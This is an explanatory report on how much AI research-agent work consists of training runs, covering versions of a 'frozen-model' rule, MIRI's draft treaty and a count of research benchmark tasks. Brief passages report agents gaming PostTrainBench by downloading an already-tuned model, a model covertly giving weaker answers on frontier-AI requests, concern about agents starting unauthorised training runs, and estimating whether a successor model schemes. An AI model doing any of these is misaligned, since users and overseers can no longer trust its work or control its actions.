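# How much of AI research agents' work consists of training runs, and what a frozen-model rule would keep

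## What would a frozen-model rule forbid, and what counts as a training run?

A frozen-model rule lets AI systems assist research as long as certain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, stay unchanged. Researchers, companies and legislators want to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build stronger AI systems. But they also want safety research to catch up, and AI agents can now do part of that research. Allowing the agents to help while forbidding training seems to serve both goals. How much they could still help depends on how much of the research consists of training runs, which nobody can measure without first defining a training run.

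### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the numbers in this function, called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A training program feeds the model an example, measures the error in its output, calculates a small change to every weight that would reduce that error, and applies the changes before moving to the next example.

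A training run is any computing job that changes a model's weights, from months of pretraining to a few minutes of fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as solved exercises or polite refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and a weight update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

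Inference means running a model without changing its weights, as when it chats, writes code or takes a test. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a paper on protecting models from harmful requests, writes this as y = M(x; θ), where a model M with weights θ turns an input x into an output y. In this notation, training-time alignment replaces θ with new weights θ′, while inference-time alignment keeps θ and acts on the input or output. In the paper's proposed system, a separate component assesses each request, refuses the clearly dangerous ones and passes the rest to the protected model with safety notes attached.

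Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As a common rule of thumb, they estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which one modern graphics processor (GPU) can do in minutes.

### The research loop

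An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and launch computing jobs. An agent that does machine-learning research repeatedly proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and evaluates the result. The language model's own weights need not change between rounds, because the agent can carry its findings forward as text.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set up such a loop for safety work. Their agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and used them to post-train a target model. The resulting model was scored on safety benchmarks, and the agents also had to preserve most of its general ability. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and to models up to 4.7 times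 larger than the target.

The same loop can be used to make a model more capable. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried different training techniques on a model with 30 billion weights and used each result to plan the next experiment. Over four rounds, it modestly improved the model's benchmark performance.

A third use of the loop, producing the next assistant, worries people most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a programme in which many copies of one model, Agent N, work with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1. The programme ends with an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and humans hand over more of the research with each generation.

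### Four versions of the rule

The word "frozen" leaves open whose weights have to stay fixed. Four versions of the rule give different answers.

- Version 1 (no successor): the assistant may train target models, but not itself or a successor. The experiments of Chen and colleagues would pass. The Agent N programme would lose the step in which the assistant trains Agent N+1, though it could keep experiments on smaller stand-ins.
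- Version 2 (size cap): the assistant may launch training runs below a stated amount of compute, whatever their purpose.
- Version 3 (human launch): the assistant may write training code, but a person must start every training run.
- Version 4 (no training): AI-assisted projects may only run models whose weights are fixed. The condition binds the whole project, so a human colleague cannot do the training on the side. A strict form forbids fitting anything at all; a lenient form still allows small analysis tools.

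No proposal appears to state a frozen-model exception, so the four versions are analytical constructs. Each isolates one condition that real proposals combine with others or leave vague. Many public calls state only an aim. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, and Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wants companies to limit its use immediately. Fortune (2026) reports on a letter in which researchers ask the US government to support tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, ask the leading laboratories for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties can verify. They want it to hold until work on alignment and safety has overtaken the race for capability, but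 they do not say whether AI may help with that work.

More political proposals resemble Version 1 than any other version. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports a softer form from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. His November 2026 proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. Both ideas need a line between self-improvement and ordinary engineering. That line is unsettled, and it is one of Jackson's main questions in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

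In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed a red line similar to Version 3, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A person who starts a job without understanding the code would still satisfy Version 3. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and to run tools that detect agents starting unauthorised training runs. A human-launch rule would need such tools too, since an agent that can write a training script and access the processors can usually start the script.

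### Size and subject in MIRI's draft agreement

Version 2 comes closest to an existing legal text, a draft treaty with commentary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and large hyperparameter searches that update parameters (a hyperparameter is a setting of the training process, such as the size of each weight change).

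Article IV then sorts runs by size. The right-hand column below converts the thresholds into hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, using the draft's figure for its peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. Real jobs run slower, and at half that speed they take twice as many hours.

| Training compute | What the draft requires | H100-hours at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval | Up to about 2,800 |
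| Above 10^22 FLOP, below the bans | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list | From about 2,800 |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Above about 28,000 |
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Above about 280,000 |

Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so the limit of 10^23 would apply to work on today's models. The middle band is also stricter than a reporting requirement, because either inspector can withhold approval.

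The draft's reporting threshold is far above what small experiments use. The fine-tuning job of 4 × 10^17 FLOP described above uses about 1/24,000 of that compute, and the 30-billion-weight model in the Live Science example could train on some 55 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. But Article IV gives no method for adding up separate runs, and an agent can launch thousands. A workable size cap would have to specify whether it applies per run, per project or per month.

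What a threshold measures matters as much as where it is set. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes that an international agency approve new training runs for models above a certain size, and suggests 1 billion parameters as an example. Read literally, that would require approval for a seven-minute fine-tuning run on a 7-billion-parameter model, which MIRI's threshold would not cover. PauseAI's upper limits (a trillion parameters, 10^25 FLOP, or expected capabilities beyond those of the 2023 model GPT-4) are looser than MIRI's ban, and PauseAI would allow training above them if developers can guarantee safety.

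Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research by subject, regardless of its size. It covers improvements to general training methods that would significantly raise capability or sharply cut the compute required, decentralised training methods that could escape monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would classify such research as either "Controlled", meaning governments monitor it, or "Banned". Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general ability.

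Scher and colleagues give a numerical reason for limiting research as well as the size of training runs. On the historical trend, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would reach the capability that requires 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is above the draft's threshold for an outright ban. A size cap with no limit on research would therefore weaken every year.

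A tiny fine-tuning experiment by an automated alignment researcher is allowed under Article IV but can fall under Article VIII if it yields a better general training method. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models includes data generation and excludes techniques that do not change parameters, such as prompting. But according to the commentary on Article VIII, the ban should also cover algorithmic advances in inference, so keeping a model's weights fixed would not be enough to make a project lawful.

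Article IV allows exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions loosen the limits on training for approved purposes, but none permits AI assistance on the condition that weights stay fixed. The draft comes closest to Version 4 in its monitoring of large chip clusters, where inspectors would check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

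MIRI's team also objects to the idea behind all four versions. They argue that if an existing model can automate much of AI development, controls on training come too late and governments must control inference as well. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously have that ability, but that judgement doesn't cover later models. They think automated alignment research might work if the field were far more cautious than it is now, but they call staking the outcome on it an "irresponsible gamble". Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it may not be safe to use.

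### Anthropic's limits of June 2026

Anthropic has already restricted one model's help with AI research based on the subject of the request. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document on the model's safety. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a paragraph in the card disclosed that Fable would, without telling the user, give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods as modified prompts, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

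Researchers protested, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. In the revised card, Anthropic describes classifiers that flag requests about a narrow set of frontier development topics: pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. In the company's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who call the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic says it is concerned that Claude could speed up other AI developers that lack comparable safeguards.

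The policy contains no condition about frozen weights. It can stop advice on a pretraining pipeline even if nobody starts a run, and by Anthropic's account it should not affect the vast majority of AI research, which would include most fine-tuning of small models. It also binds Anthropic's customers but not Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, attacked that asymmetry in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. Howard does not want a slowdown, but he argued that if slowing down is the aim, the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else keeps access. That would apply Version 1 to a single company and ban a wider range of subject matter.

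### Borderline cases

Much alignment research falls between plain inference and plain training. Several of its tools work on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

A linear probe is a small formula that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. Fitting the probe sets its own weights but doesn't change the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a mix of a few features from a long list. Training one doesn't change the studied model either, but it can be a substantial job when that model is large, and the autoencoder may no longer be a "small analysis tool".

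A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations as it runs, to shift its behaviour in a particular way. The researcher can often compute the vector by subtracting one average activation from another, which involves no training, or find it with gradients, which is much like fitting a probe. Adding a constant vector at some layer has the same effect as changing that layer's bias weights, so whether "a weight changed" can depend on whether the engineer stores the vector separately or in the biases.

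The same looseness applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and runs the model with W + BA. The original weights are frozen, but the model being run is different, and any rule that exempted adapters would exempt a large part of ordinary fine-tuning. Weight merging averages the weights of two or more existing models, which changes every weight but needs almost no compute. A plain average involves no optimisation, so it seems to fall outside MIRI's definition of a training run, but the broader definition, a job that changes a model's weights, includes it.

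The remaining cases involve only inference, at least when they happen. Prompt optimisation searches automatically for better instructions, sampling produces text that someone may later use to train a model, and checkpoint evaluation tests a saved copy of a model's weights.

The table applies each version to a target model that is neither the assistant nor its successor, unless a cell states otherwise.

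| Case | Version 1 (no successor) | Version 2 (size cap) | Version 3 (human launch) | Version 4 (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | A person starts the fit, unless the rule exempts analysis tools | Strict: no. Lenient: yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Yes, below the cap | A person starts it | Strict: no. Lenient: depends on its size |
| Steering vector | Yes | Yes | Yes if averaged; treated like a probe if optimised | Yes if averaged; treated like a probe if optimised |
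| LoRA adapter | Yes, but not on the assistant itself | Yes, below the cap | A person starts it | No |
| Weight merge | Yes, unless the result is a successor | Yes, at almost any cap | A person starts it | No |
| Prompt optimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling data for later training | Yes; unclear if the data go to a successor | Yes | Yes; a person starts the later run | No, if the project then trains on the data |
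| Evaluating a checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the checkpoint already exists |

Version 1 is weakest in the row on sampling, because an assistant that writes a successor's training data influences the successor's weights without changing them directly. MIRI's drafters count data generation among the methods of building frontier models, and a drafter of Version 1 would probably want to do the same. Every version allows prompt optimisation, even when it makes the assistant itself much better at research.

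### Why a share needs a unit

"Half of the work is training" can mean several things. In an invented project, an agent spends three hours reading and writing code, then fine-tunes a model on eight GPUs for five hours and tests the result on two GPUs for two hours. A GPU-hour (one processor reserved for one hour, whether or not it is computing) costs $3, and the agent's tokens cost $60.

| Unit | What the share counts | Training in the example |
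|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tokens the assistant reads and writes to start and watch training runs, out of all its tokens | 5% (assumed) |
| Agent time | Hours of the agent's session during which a training run is in progress | 5 of 10 hours, 50% |
| Money | Spending on training runs, out of spending on processors and tokens together | $120 of $192, about 63% |
| GPU-hours | Processor time held by training runs, out of all processor time for experiments | 40 of 44, about 91% |
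| Tasks | Tasks that need at least one new training run, out of all tasks | 1 of 1, 100% |

Each unit mismeasures the work in a different way. A count of tasks treats an afternoon's exercise the same as a month's project. Agent time includes waiting, when the agent can work on something else. GPU-hours usually leave out the processors that run the assistant, because its developer hosts them and charges by the token. Spending changes with rental prices, and token counts barely reflect a job that runs unattended overnight.

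The last row of the table also differs from the others because it measures training-dependent work, which includes more than training itself. A task is training-dependent if its result requires at least one new training run. Only the five-hour job is training, but the coding before it and the tests after it depend on that run, because without it there is no new model to test. Comparing two published models is not training-dependent, because both are already trained.

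The rule's versions affect this project differently. Version 4 removes all ten hours, unless the agent can answer the question with existing models. Version 3 delays the job until a person starts it. Version 2 has no effect under a cap like MIRI's 10^22 FLOP, since 40 GPU-hours on an H100 at peak speed total about one seventieth of that. Version 1 has no effect unless the target is a successor. Estimating these losses across a field requires knowing how many tasks depend on training runs, how large the runs are, how often agents launch them, and what the trained models are for. Published logs and benchmarks rarely record all four.

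## How many research-agent benchmark tasks require training a model?

Seven benchmarks that test AI agents on machine-learning research contain 203 tasks, and about 90% of those tasks require at least one new training run. An eighth, CORE-Bench, has enough tasks to change that figure by itself. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, are the easiest place to count training-dependent tasks because their designers publish what each task requires. Research as a whole probably depends on training less than the benchmarks do, since designers pick tasks that a program can score and that fit a small budget.

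### A rule for sorting the tasks

Every task falls under one of three codes.

- Training required: success needs at least one new training run.
- Training optional: an agent could also succeed with a fixed model or an ordinary program.
- No training: the task does not involve changing a model's weights.

Success means whatever the benchmark rewards, such as beating a published result or reaching the score of a contest's medal winners. Each task's code depends on the scoring rules, including any rules against cheating. If a fixed model could earn the score, training is optional, even when every agent chooses to train. Only tasks coded "training required" count as training-dependent.

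### Benchmarks built around training

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 competitions involving images, text, signals and tables from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. A typical competition supplies labelled examples and asks for predictions on examples whose labels are hidden. Chan and colleagues say the competitions test skills in training models, preparing datasets and running experiments, so all 75 count here as requiring training.

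That block code is probably a little too high. Two of the competitions involve text normalisation, turning written forms such as "3 km" into the words a person would speak, which an agent could attempt with hand-written rules and a lookup table. Another involves classifying photographs as dogs or cats, which many published image models can already do. Finding out whether such shortcuts would win a medal would require checking each competition.

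All 48 tasks in *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) count as requiring training, because the benchmark includes only papers whose training code could be run. In each task, an agent receives a research paper, its code, its dataset and its published result, and must try to beat that result. To select the papers, human workers tried to start the training loop of each of about 380 candidates on a single GPU. They dropped a paper if training did not start or would take more than 24 hours.

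DeltaML-Bench's scoring also enforces training. For training tasks, an automated audit checks for saved model weights of a plausible size, logs that cover enough batches of data, and an error that falls over time. A submission without saved weights is invalid. An agent that beat the published result with a frozen model could therefore still fail the audit.

PostTrainBench has the clearest rule about training. An agent receives a base language model (one that has only been through pretraining), a target test and ten hours on one H100, and must raise the model's score on the test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) breaks the job into finding data, choosing a training recipe, training and repeating. Some agents instead downloaded a version of the model that its developer had already fine-tuned. *PostTrainBench* (2026) classes this as reward hacking, which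 means earning a score without doing the intended work. The rules therefore forbid an available solution that keeps the model fixed.

The number of tasks in PostTrainBench depends on the edition. An early count lists 20 model-test pairs, from four base models and five target tests. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results on seven tests, covering mathematics, science questions, programming, tool use, health advice and open-ended chat. Four models and seven tests make 28 pairs, all of which require training.

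### Benchmarks with some fixed-model tasks

RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2024, has only seven environments, but they are more varied. Each is a self-contained research problem with a starting solution to improve.

- Training required (4): *Optimize LLM Foundry* asks for a faster fine-tuning script that still produces the same model. *Scaling Law Experiment* uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. *Restricted Architecture MLM* asks for a language model built without some common operations, such as division. *Finetune GPT-2 for QA* uses reinforcement learning to turn a small, old model into a chatbot.
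- Training optional (1): *Fix Embedding* supplies a model whose embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, are in the wrong order. Retraining them is one repair, but an agent could also try to work out the right order.
- No training (2): *Optimize a Kernel* asks for faster GPU code for a single calculation. *Scaffolding for Rust CodeContests* asks for prompts and a surrounding program that help a fixed model solve programming problems.

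A ban on training would therefore leave only two environments untouched, kernel optimisation and agent scaffolding. Both are also capability work, because faster GPU code can make later training cheaper and better scaffolding makes an agent more useful.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers and no starting code. According to the paper, agents must write the code to train and validate a model. In most tasks, however, the scorer receives only a file of predictions, and agents may use published models that are already trained, so training may not be necessary.

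The instructions and the scoring differ widely in one AIRS-Bench task, which uses SVAMP, a dataset of short arithmetic word problems. The score is the share of correct answers, and agents try to beat the best published human result, 94.2%. That result comes from a paper on prompting a language model to understand a problem before solving it, so it involved no training.

All 20 tasks require training if we go by their instructions, but only eight do if we go by their scoring rules. Five of those eight involve predicting properties of molecules and proteins, and three involve forecasting time series. In both areas, a general-purpose language model is a poor substitute for a purpose-built one. Training is optional for the other 12 tasks, of which four are on question answering, three on extracting or matching text, two on text classification, two on code and one on mathematics. This split is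 a judgement about categories of task, and it may overcount the tasks where training is optional, because the newest models that Lupidi and colleagues stored for the agents date from 2021.

ResearchGym has only five tasks, but each is a full research problem. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five papers that won distinction at major conferences in 2025, removed the authors' method from the code, and asked agents to invent their own. Three of the tasks require training:

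- teaching an image classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones
- splitting materials-science text into better tokens, then training models that use them
- choosing which past experience a reinforcement-learning system should learn from again

A fourth task asks for a better way to explain a classifier's decisions about time series. The usual method calculates how the output would change if each input changed slightly. This uses the same calculus as training but doesn't change the weights, so an agent that has a trained classifier needs no training run, and the task counts as optional. In the main experiment, an agent based on GPT-5 made 15 attempts across the five tasks, and only one beat both the supplied methods and the human authors' solution. That attempt was on this task, but one success is far too little to show that agents do better when they don't have to train.

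Garikaparthi and colleagues also divide their five tasks into 39 sub-tasks. Counting these would add little information, because most sub-tasks test the same method on another dataset. The materials-science task alone has 12 sub-tasks, so it would make up almost a third of the count.

### A doubtful case: adapting a model during its test

The fifth ResearchGym task concerns systems that find an image from a description, or a description from an image. Such a system works less well when users' queries differ from its training examples. The task is to develop a test-time adaptation method, which corrects this while the system is in use, without labelled answers.

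In the most common approach, the system processes a batch of queries and measures its uncertainty, called entropy, about the right match for each one. It then changes some of its weights slightly to reduce that entropy and moves on to the next batch. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that every method their agents proposed for this task, under names such as MADER and CORA, relied on reducing entropy.

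This counts as training because the weights change. It is an odd example, since each update is tiny and happens during an evaluation. Many engineers would call the whole process inference.

The scorer measures how often the correct item comes first in the results, so any method that improves that number would count, whether or not it changes the model's weights. Fixed-weight methods exist for similar problems. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, a 2024 paper on image classification, describes one that searches for a small extra input that makes the model work better on the new data. Training is therefore optional for the retrieval task.

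The versions of the frozen-model rule treat it as follows.

- Version 1 (no successor) allows it, since an image-search system is not a successor to the assistant.
- Version 2 (size cap) allows it at any plausible cap.
- Version 3 (human launch) would be awkward. Each evaluation of a weight-changing method contains training, so a person would have to start every evaluation.
- Version 4 (no training) allows only methods that leave the weights fixed. The strict form would also forbid learning an extra input, which leaves simple corrections such as rescaling the match scores. The lenient form might allow the extra input as a small fitted tool.

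Version 4 still lets an agent attempt the task, but it rules out every method the agents chose in practice. The effect on performance is uncertain. In finding text from images, the best supplied method ranked the right item first 60.65% of the time and the original paper's method did so 63.35% of the time, a total gain of 2.7 percentage points. A fixed-weight method might achieve the same gain or none of it. A task coded "optional" can still be done under Version 4, but the answer may be worse.

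### Replication tasks and credit for unrun code

Two of the benchmarks test whether agents can reproduce other people's research. In PaperBench, an agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and writes all the code needed to repeat the paper's experiments. According to *PaperBench* (2025), the agent may not look at the authors' code and must supply a script, reproduce.sh, that runs everything from start to finish.

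The grading rubric for each paper is a tree of requirements developed with that paper's authors. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 graded items. Each item at the end of a branch belongs to one of three types.

- Code development: the submission contains a correct implementation of some part of the paper.
- Execution: the code for that part actually ran.
- Result match: the output agrees with what the paper reports.

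Each of these items passes or fails. A larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the items beneath it, and this averaging continues up the tree to a single score for the paper. An agent that writes perfect code but never runs anything can therefore earn every mark for code development and no others. For example, if one part of a rubric gave code a weight of 2, and execution and matching results a weight of 1 each, unrun code could earn 50% of the marks for that part. The actual share differs between papers because each rubric has its own weights.

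Researchers often use PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper form of the benchmark that grades only the code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes it as a check of the implementation that needs neither execution nor results. An agent can earn a high Code-Dev score under every version of the frozen-model rule, since no training is involved. But unrun code doesn't show whether the paper's claims hold. Under Version 3 the work could continue, because a person could start the agent's script, but under Version 4 it would end once the code was written.

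The census counts a paper as requiring training if a full replication needs it, and 17 of the 20 papers meet that test. The clearest exception is *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, which changes how a fixed language model chooses its next word. Training counts as optional for two others because their main results come from models with fixed weights, though some of their comparisons involve training. These are the paper on adaptation with only forward passes and *LCA-on-the-Line*, which tests whether a measure of the severity of a model's mistakes can predict its accuracy on unfamiliar images.

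CORE-Bench is harder to classify. It has 270 tasks, one at each of three difficulty levels for 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent answers questions about the output of each paper's code. At the easiest level the agent is given the output, so at least 90 tasks involve no training. At the other two levels the agent must run the code, and whether that trains a model depends on the paper.

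The selection process suggests that many of these programs need little computation. *CORE-Bench* (2024) began with 5,090 packages of code and data on CodeOcean, a site for sharing reproducible research, and filtered them by ten criteria, one of which was that a fairly simple command could run the whole package. The paper's example command runs a script whose name suggests that it tests a classifier. Many of the social-science and medical papers probably fit statistical regressions, which sets a handful of coefficients but trains no AI model in the ordinary sense. Without a package-by-package count, the share of CORE-Bench tasks that require training could be anywhere from zero to two thirds.

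### The count

| Benchmark | Tasks | Training required | Training optional | No training | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 57% |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40% |
| ResearchGym | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| PaperBench | 20 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 85% |
| PostTrainBench | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| DeltaML-Bench | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
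| Pooled, seven benchmarks | 203 | 183 | 17 | 3 | 90% |
| CORE-Bench (not pooled) | 270 | 0 to 180 | Unknown | At least 90 | 0% to 67% |

Three of the 203 pooled tasks involve no training, and another 17 would remain under Version 4 if agents found a fixed-model method. Version 4 would exclude the other 183.

MLE-bench supplies 37% of the pooled tasks, so its block code strongly affects the pooled share of tasks that require training. Excluding MLE-bench makes that share 84%. Including only its Lite subset, which *The FM Agent* (2025) describes as the 22 easiest competitions, makes it 87%. The equally weighted average of the seven benchmarks' shares is 77%.

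Errors in coding the tasks could change the result more than the choice of average does. If 30 of the 75 Kaggle competitions accept a fixed model, the pooled share would fall from 90% to 75%. If AIRS-Bench were coded by its instructions instead of its scorer, the share would rise to 96%. Adding CORE-Bench's 270 tasks would put the share somewhere between 39% and 77%. A pooled figure means little when one benchmark can have more tasks than all the others combined.

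The size of the runs is much less uncertain. MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym allow at most 24 hours per attempt, and DeltaML-Bench and PostTrainBench allow less. One H100 running at peak speed for 24 hours performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. RE-Bench allows the most compute, up to eight H100s for up to 32 hours according to Garikaparthi and colleagues, which is still under a tenth of the threshold. A size cap at that level would therefore not affect any single attempt. Version 1 would not affect these tasks either, because the target models are small classifiers, forecasters and language models that nobody intends as successors. The census matters for Version 3 and especially for Version 4.

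### From benchmarks to research at large

Benchmark designers filter candidate tasks heavily, so the 203 tasks are not a random sample of research. Most of the filters affect how many of the remaining tasks need training.

| What designers select for | What they leave out | Effect on the share of tasks that require training |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic score | Theory, surveys, conceptual arguments, audits that need expert judgement | Too high |
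| Contests, leaderboards and code with a working training loop | Studies of existing models | Too high |
| A small GPU budget | Large training experiments | Too low |
| A small GPU budget and little paid access to models | Studies that run larger models or query commercial ones | Too high |
| Code that runs quickly and simply | Long training jobs | Too low |

ResearchGym's filters show several of these effects at once. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 distinguished papers from leading conferences. They removed surveys, analyses, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and papers that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. That left 90 papers, about 6% of the original list, from which people chose the final five.

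Some of the discarded papers would have counted as fixed-model research. The team excluded work that relies heavily on commercial language models, because each experiment would have cost too much. It also excluded *FaithfulRAG*, a method that helps a language model handle conflicts between what it has learned and the documents it is given, because a 7-billion-weight model did not fit within the memory limit. *ConceptAttention*, which studies what image generators represent internally, was excluded for a similar reason. A tight GPU budget can therefore rule out fixed-model research as well as large training runs, since running a large model can take more memory than training a small one.

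Leaving out large experiments has the opposite effect, but mostly on measures other than the share of tasks. Moukpe and colleagues acknowledge that DeltaML-Bench does not represent work that needs many machines or weeks of computing. Adding ten such projects to the 203 tasks would barely change the share of tasks that require training, even if all ten did. It would greatly change training's share of GPU-hours, because one large run can use more GPU time than all the small ones combined.

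The replication benchmarks' preference for simple code probably lowers the share of their tasks that require training a model. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for drawing on projects that were already reproducible. A package that reruns reliably from one command is less likely than the code for an average machine-learning paper to contain a long training job.

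Drawing tasks from leaderboards and contests favors model training most strongly. Entrants in Kaggle's prediction contests normally fit a model to the supplied data. AIRS-Bench and DeltaML-Bench both took their candidate tasks from Papers With Code, a website that ranked published methods by their test scores. Lupidi and colleagues also required each dataset to have separate training and test portions. Neither benchmark could have included a project that audits a deployed model or argues that a popular test measures the wrong thing.

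The age and subject of the tasks also affect how many require training. Only one of DeltaML-Bench's 48 tasks is about language, while 23 are about images. Many Kaggle contests date from when each new problem needed its own model. Researchers who study large language models can often prompt an existing model and analyse its outputs, so a benchmark built from their current work would probably contain more tasks where training is optional.

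Counting only benchmarks that involve experiments raises the share. Lupidi and colleagues list another benchmark, ResearchBench, in which a model proposes hypotheses for 1,386 papers but never tests them. Adding those as separate tasks would lower the pooled share to 12%. That figure would be no more informative than 90%, because nobody chose the number of tasks in either benchmark to match how researchers divide their time.

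*FML-bench* (2025) argues that MLE-bench's heavy emphasis on managing data, organising experiments and formatting submissions may draw attention away from machine learning itself. An agent could spend most of a competition on such work, and the whole competition would still count as training required in the census. Logs of GPU use and counts of training scripts directly measure how much of the agent's work is training.

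Overall, the filters that inflate the task share look stronger than those that reduce it. The size of the correction depends on how much research resembles the benchmarks. If half of all research tasks were similar to the pooled ones, and a fifth of the rest needed training, the overall share would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. If four fifths were similar, it would be 76%. The proportion of similar tasks and the proportion of the rest that need training are both guesses, and they affect the answer more than any plausible recoding of ResearchGym or RE-Bench would. The benchmarks do support the narrower claim that a ban on training would remove most tasks in which an agent has to produce a better machine-learning model and a program scores the result.

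## Where do an automated researcher's hours, GPU time and money go?

In one closely logged project, a team of AI agents spent 3.6% of its time reasoning and 87% waiting for computing jobs to finish. Training runs took 54% of the available GPU time and about 53% of the money. But almost all of the project depended on training, because the agents used most of the remaining GPU time to test the models they had trained or to generate text for further training.

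### The Athanor campaign

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name that lets agents run post-training experiments on real GPUs. They gave each of four agents a server with eight GPUs and a single goal, to raise the test scores of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as high as possible. The model has 4 billion weights and had received only pretraining. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

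The agents could read each other's work and copy each other's models, but they could not use another model as a teacher and received no research advice from people. In 104 hours they launched 500 jobs and raised the model's average score on six kinds of test from 15.9 to 67.3. The version post-trained by Qwen's developer scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, the two models also scored about the same, at 48.2 and 47.9.

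The agents got there by combining four known methods.

- Fine-tuning: each agent trained the base model on its own mixture of roughly 300,000 to 600,000 public examples.
- Reinforcement learning: the agents used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours an answer if it scores better than the model's other answers to the same problem.
- Merging: the agents averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained.
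- Self-distillation: a merged model wrote four answers to each problem, and the agents fine-tuned it on the shortest correct one.

### Working and waiting

Four agents over 104 hours make about 416 agent-hours. The agents spent about 9% of that time reasoning or running commands, with reasoning alone taking 15 hours. They spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs, and the remaining 4% or so falls into neither group.

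The agents wait so long because their jobs take much longer than their own turns. Half of the turns lasted four seconds or less, while the median GRPO job took 1.6 hours and the median full evaluation took 26 minutes. A waiting agent uses no tokens, so these hours add no inference cost.

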